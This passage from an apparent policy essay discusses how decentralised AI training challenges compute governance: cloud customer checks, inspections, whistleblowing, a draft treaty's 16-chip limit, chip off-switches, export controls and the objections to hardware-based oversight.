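Customer identification, which banks already practise, would require a cloud company to find out who ultimately owns a customer, who runs it and what it wants the chips for. Egan and Heim propose adding a warning system, in which the cloud company would count each customer's chip-hours and raise an alert at a set fraction of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

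These warnings work poorly if each company keeps its own count. Suppose three cloud companies each rent 40,000 H100s to the same customer for one run and set the alert at half of California's threshold. All three alerts would go off on the thirtieth day, ten days after the whole run passed the threshold. If the companies combined their counts daily, an alert at half the threshold would go off on the tenth day. Seferis and Fist's check for divided training runs depends on this kind of record-sharing.

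Executive Order 14110, since revoked, called for American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers. The November 2026 rule on remote access gives exporters a reason to find out who a data centre's large customers are, though it regulates the chips, not the exchange of records between cloud companies. Kryś and colleagues judged in 2025 that work on customer identification was moving too slowly to deal with divided training runs.

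Inspections need no new technology, but they take a lot of staff, and the same staff can visit each site less often when a cluster is dispersed. An agency that can make ten visits a year could inspect a single campus almost every month, or each of 20 sites every other year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a scheme for auditing AI developers in which the strictest level includes short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception. Its proposers did not yet consider that level feasible.

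Dispersal might make whistleblowing more effective, because more sites usually need more technicians, suppliers and guards. If each of 100 people who knew about an illegal project had a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63 percent,

and with 300 people it would be 95 percent. This is optimistic, since colleagues influence one another and a careful employer tells few of them what the work is for. In a volunteer project, the contributors may not know that they are breaking a rule.

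*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, but of unclear effectiveness. In May 2026 the US Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, according to Senator Warner's office's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). The act would give people incentives to report illegal chip exports to the Bureau of Industry and Security, but it does not deal with undeclared training.

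### A treaty limit of 16 chips

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, goes much further than any existing law. A coalition of countries led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU threshold. Smaller runs above 10^22 would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep a group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and have roughly a six-thousandth of the capacity in Executive Order 14110's definition of a cluster.

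If small clusters work alone, the limit on clusters helps enforce the limits on total operations. At half their peak speed, 16 H100s would take 15 days to reach 10^22 operations and four years to reach 10^24. But small clusters can also work together, as they did for INTELLECT-1. Each of its servers had eight H100s, well under the cluster limit, but the whole run used about 6 × 10^22 operations and would have needed approval. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a simulation study at the same institute, Rahman (2026) finds that limits based on cluster speed alone leave a gap, and recommends also tracking chips and limiting memory.

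The treaty would also restrict research that makes verification harder, which could plausibly include research on training with infrequent synchronisation. Scher and colleagues concede that it would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and America's lead, impose costs on industry, risk leaks of sensitive information and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They also say the political will for it did not exist in 2025. They think the treaty is worth its drawbacks because they consider even a 10 percent chance of human extinction unacceptable. Someone who puts the risk much lower could reasonably disagree.

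### Mueller's objection

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, opposes governing AI through its hardware. *It's just distributed computing* argues that AI is many applications of a worldwide system of computers rather than a single technology. It argues that a government that wants to control AI as a general capability must therefore control data, computing power, networks and software together, which in Mueller's words "means total control of distributed computing". He would instead regulate particular uses, such as selecting job applicants or driving a car. *Rethinking AI Governance* (Mueller, 2024) adds that system-wide restrictions would harm free expression, competition and the freedom to experiment.

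Supporters of hardware oversight can reply that they don't want it to cover all computers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers only work that occupies thousands of AI chips for months, and the American rule on remote access starts at the equivalent of about 760 H100s. Neither affects an office computer or an ordinary website. Rules about how AI is used can also come too late. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, governments would want to know before anyone used it for that.

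Mueller's objection is weak against the laws now in force, but it becomes stronger as the limits fall. The draft treaty combines a 16-chip limit with restrictions on research, so it would already place substantial controls on both computing power and software. If volunteers could train dangerous models on gaming computers, a rule about specialised chips would not cover them, and extending it to gaming computers would affect millions of people who have nothing to do with AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls this the strongest sceptical position. It concedes that the largest training runs could become harder to detect physically within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling.

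### Few owners

Transformer reached a more reassuring conclusion in 2025, because few companies can train the most advanced models. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases, however many sites the chips went to. A programme for sharing cloud companies' records would expose a customer who split a training run among several of them. Transformer also argued that a secret network of smaller sites would still be conspicuous, because it would need large buildings and a great deal of new fibre.

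The fibre argument is weaker now, since companies can use existing fibre and newer training methods need much less of it. The argument about purchases is much stronger, although the five million chips that Epoch AI couldn't trace are a reason for caution. If even a tenth of them were as fast as H100s and belonged to one secretive owner, that owner could do a training run the size of Grok 4's in about 20 days. This is an extreme case, and governments may be able to trace chips that public researchers can't, because they can ask the manufacturers for their sales records.

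Import AI (2025), a newsletter by Jack Clark of Anthropic, seemed to reach the opposite conclusion from Google's early scaling results. It argued that distributed training breaks some assumptions of AI policy, because developers can use several separate groups of chips instead of one. This undermines rules based on the size of a building or cluster, but it doesn't increase the number of chip owners.

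Transformer expected reinforcement learning to complicate oversight, since it needs fewer exchanges between chips and so less fibre and smaller sites. If a large company divided the work as in INTELLECT-2, purchase records would still show who owned the chips, but not whether the chips were used for training or for a commercial service.

### Shutting down a training run

Kryś and colleagues are more worried about projects without an owner. A developer who publishes a model's parameters can't take them back, but anyone who wants to run the model for many users still needs specialised chips. Most of these are in large data centres, where authorities can intervene. In a true peer-to-peer network, however, the participants' machines would assign the work, combine the updates and replace any machine that dropped out. A government trying to stop the training would have no organiser to contact and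 no building to close. Kryś and colleagues think such a network might also run finished models.

Even Covenant-72B relied on organisations that an authority could have approached. That may change, because some projects have stated that they aim for full decentralisation. The models' capability also matters, since shutting down a network that trains mediocre models is not urgent.

Google's learners can continue after one site closes, but Google's managers can still stop all of them, and a court can order the managers to do so. For a company with many sites, dispersal therefore matters mainly if the owner is beyond the government's reach or if there is no time to go through the owner.

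Off-switches inside the chips would restore some physical control. In one proposal, a GPU whose licence expired would fall to 1 percent of its normal performance. The main objection is that most countries import their AI chips and would resent a foreign government's ability to disable them. Some researchers suggest requiring several governments to agree before anyone can switch off a chip, but nobody has designed such a system in detail. The text of the Chip Security Act rules out any reading that would require kill switches, according to *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the campaign group CAIS Action Fund.

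### Whether export controls still matter

Kryś and colleagues expect export controls on chips to remain useful, because training with infrequent synchronisation lets developers arrange their chips differently but does not reduce the number they need. The experiments support this view, since training with extra copies of a model usually took slightly more computation. Kryś and colleagues also expect the largest companies to keep their lead by adopting any improvement that volunteers discover. They suggest extending the controls to memory speed and to the network equipment inside machines.

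Chatham House (2026) argues that export controls alone will largely fail to slow China's progress, partly because of smuggling but more fundamentally because they treat hardware as the key to AI capabilities, an assumption it considers outdated. DeepSeek-V3 offers some support for this view, because limited hardware didn't keep its engineers far behind. It also offers some support for the opposing view that hardware still matters, because they relied on NVIDIA chips.

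The two positions also concern different questions. More chips can remain an advantage, as Kryś and colleagues maintain, even if withholding them doesn't preserve America's lead for long. The advantage matters more for oversight than the lead does, because registries and customer checks are useful as long as the most capable models need many chips.

### Spreading power and protecting data

Kryś and colleagues also see benefits in decentralised training. If a few companies own all the most capable models, everyone else depends on their prices and decisions. People who trained a model together could own it jointly. Decentralised training could also use private data that owners won't hand over to an AI company, such as conversations, security camera recordings and data from cars. The data would stay where it is and participants would share only updates to the model, so countries could cooperate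 on a model without sending their citizens' data abroad.

INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B have so far opened AI development to small companies and wealthy enthusiasts, which is a real change from a dozen large companies, but most people still can't take part. INTELLECT-1's contributors supplied servers with eight H100s, which cost about $250,000 each in 2025 at the prices Scher and colleagues give. Covenant-72B's participants used newer and faster chips.

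The privacy benefit is also unproven at this scale, because Covenant-72B was trained on text assigned to its participants, not on their private files. Keeping data on participants' own machines does not guarantee privacy either, because the updates they share are computed from that data and may reveal some of it.

Private data would also make a decentralised run harder to check. Covenant-72B's Gauntlet program could score contributions only because it had the participants' text. A verifier would also need the data to recompute a training step. Protected hardware might let a verifier check the work without seeing the data, but in April 2026 the security features on AI chips did not yet support jobs that run on many GPUs.

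Mueller and the supporters of verification agree that oversight itself risks concentrating power. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends limiting oversight to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement through hardware. Decentralisation could then continue below the threshold for oversight, which would satisfy many of its supporters if the threshold stayed high.

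### Facts in dispute

How high the limit can stay depends on how quickly the computation needed for a given capability falls. If it halved every year, work that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^24 in less than seven years. Governments that feared what today's most advanced models can do would then have to police runs as small as those in the draft treaty, and Mueller's objection would apply in full. If they feared only whichever models were the most advanced at the time, they could raise the limit as the leading companies used more computation, and Transformer's list of owners would remain short.

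The participants also disagree about how many chips people outside the large companies can pool. Decentralised training would eventually catch up with the leading models if it followed Epoch AI's growth trend, but at the slower rate seen since INTELLECT-1 it would stay about as far behind as it is now. A reliable count of chips by owner would help to settle this, and also what the untraced five million chips are used for.

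Cooperation between governments is harder to measure. Transformer's argument depends on cloud companies sharing records, and Seferis and Fist expect politics to be the main obstacle to that. Companies in one country can share records under one law, but nobody has yet shown that American and Chinese cloud companies would do so. A national scheme would miss a customer who rents from both.
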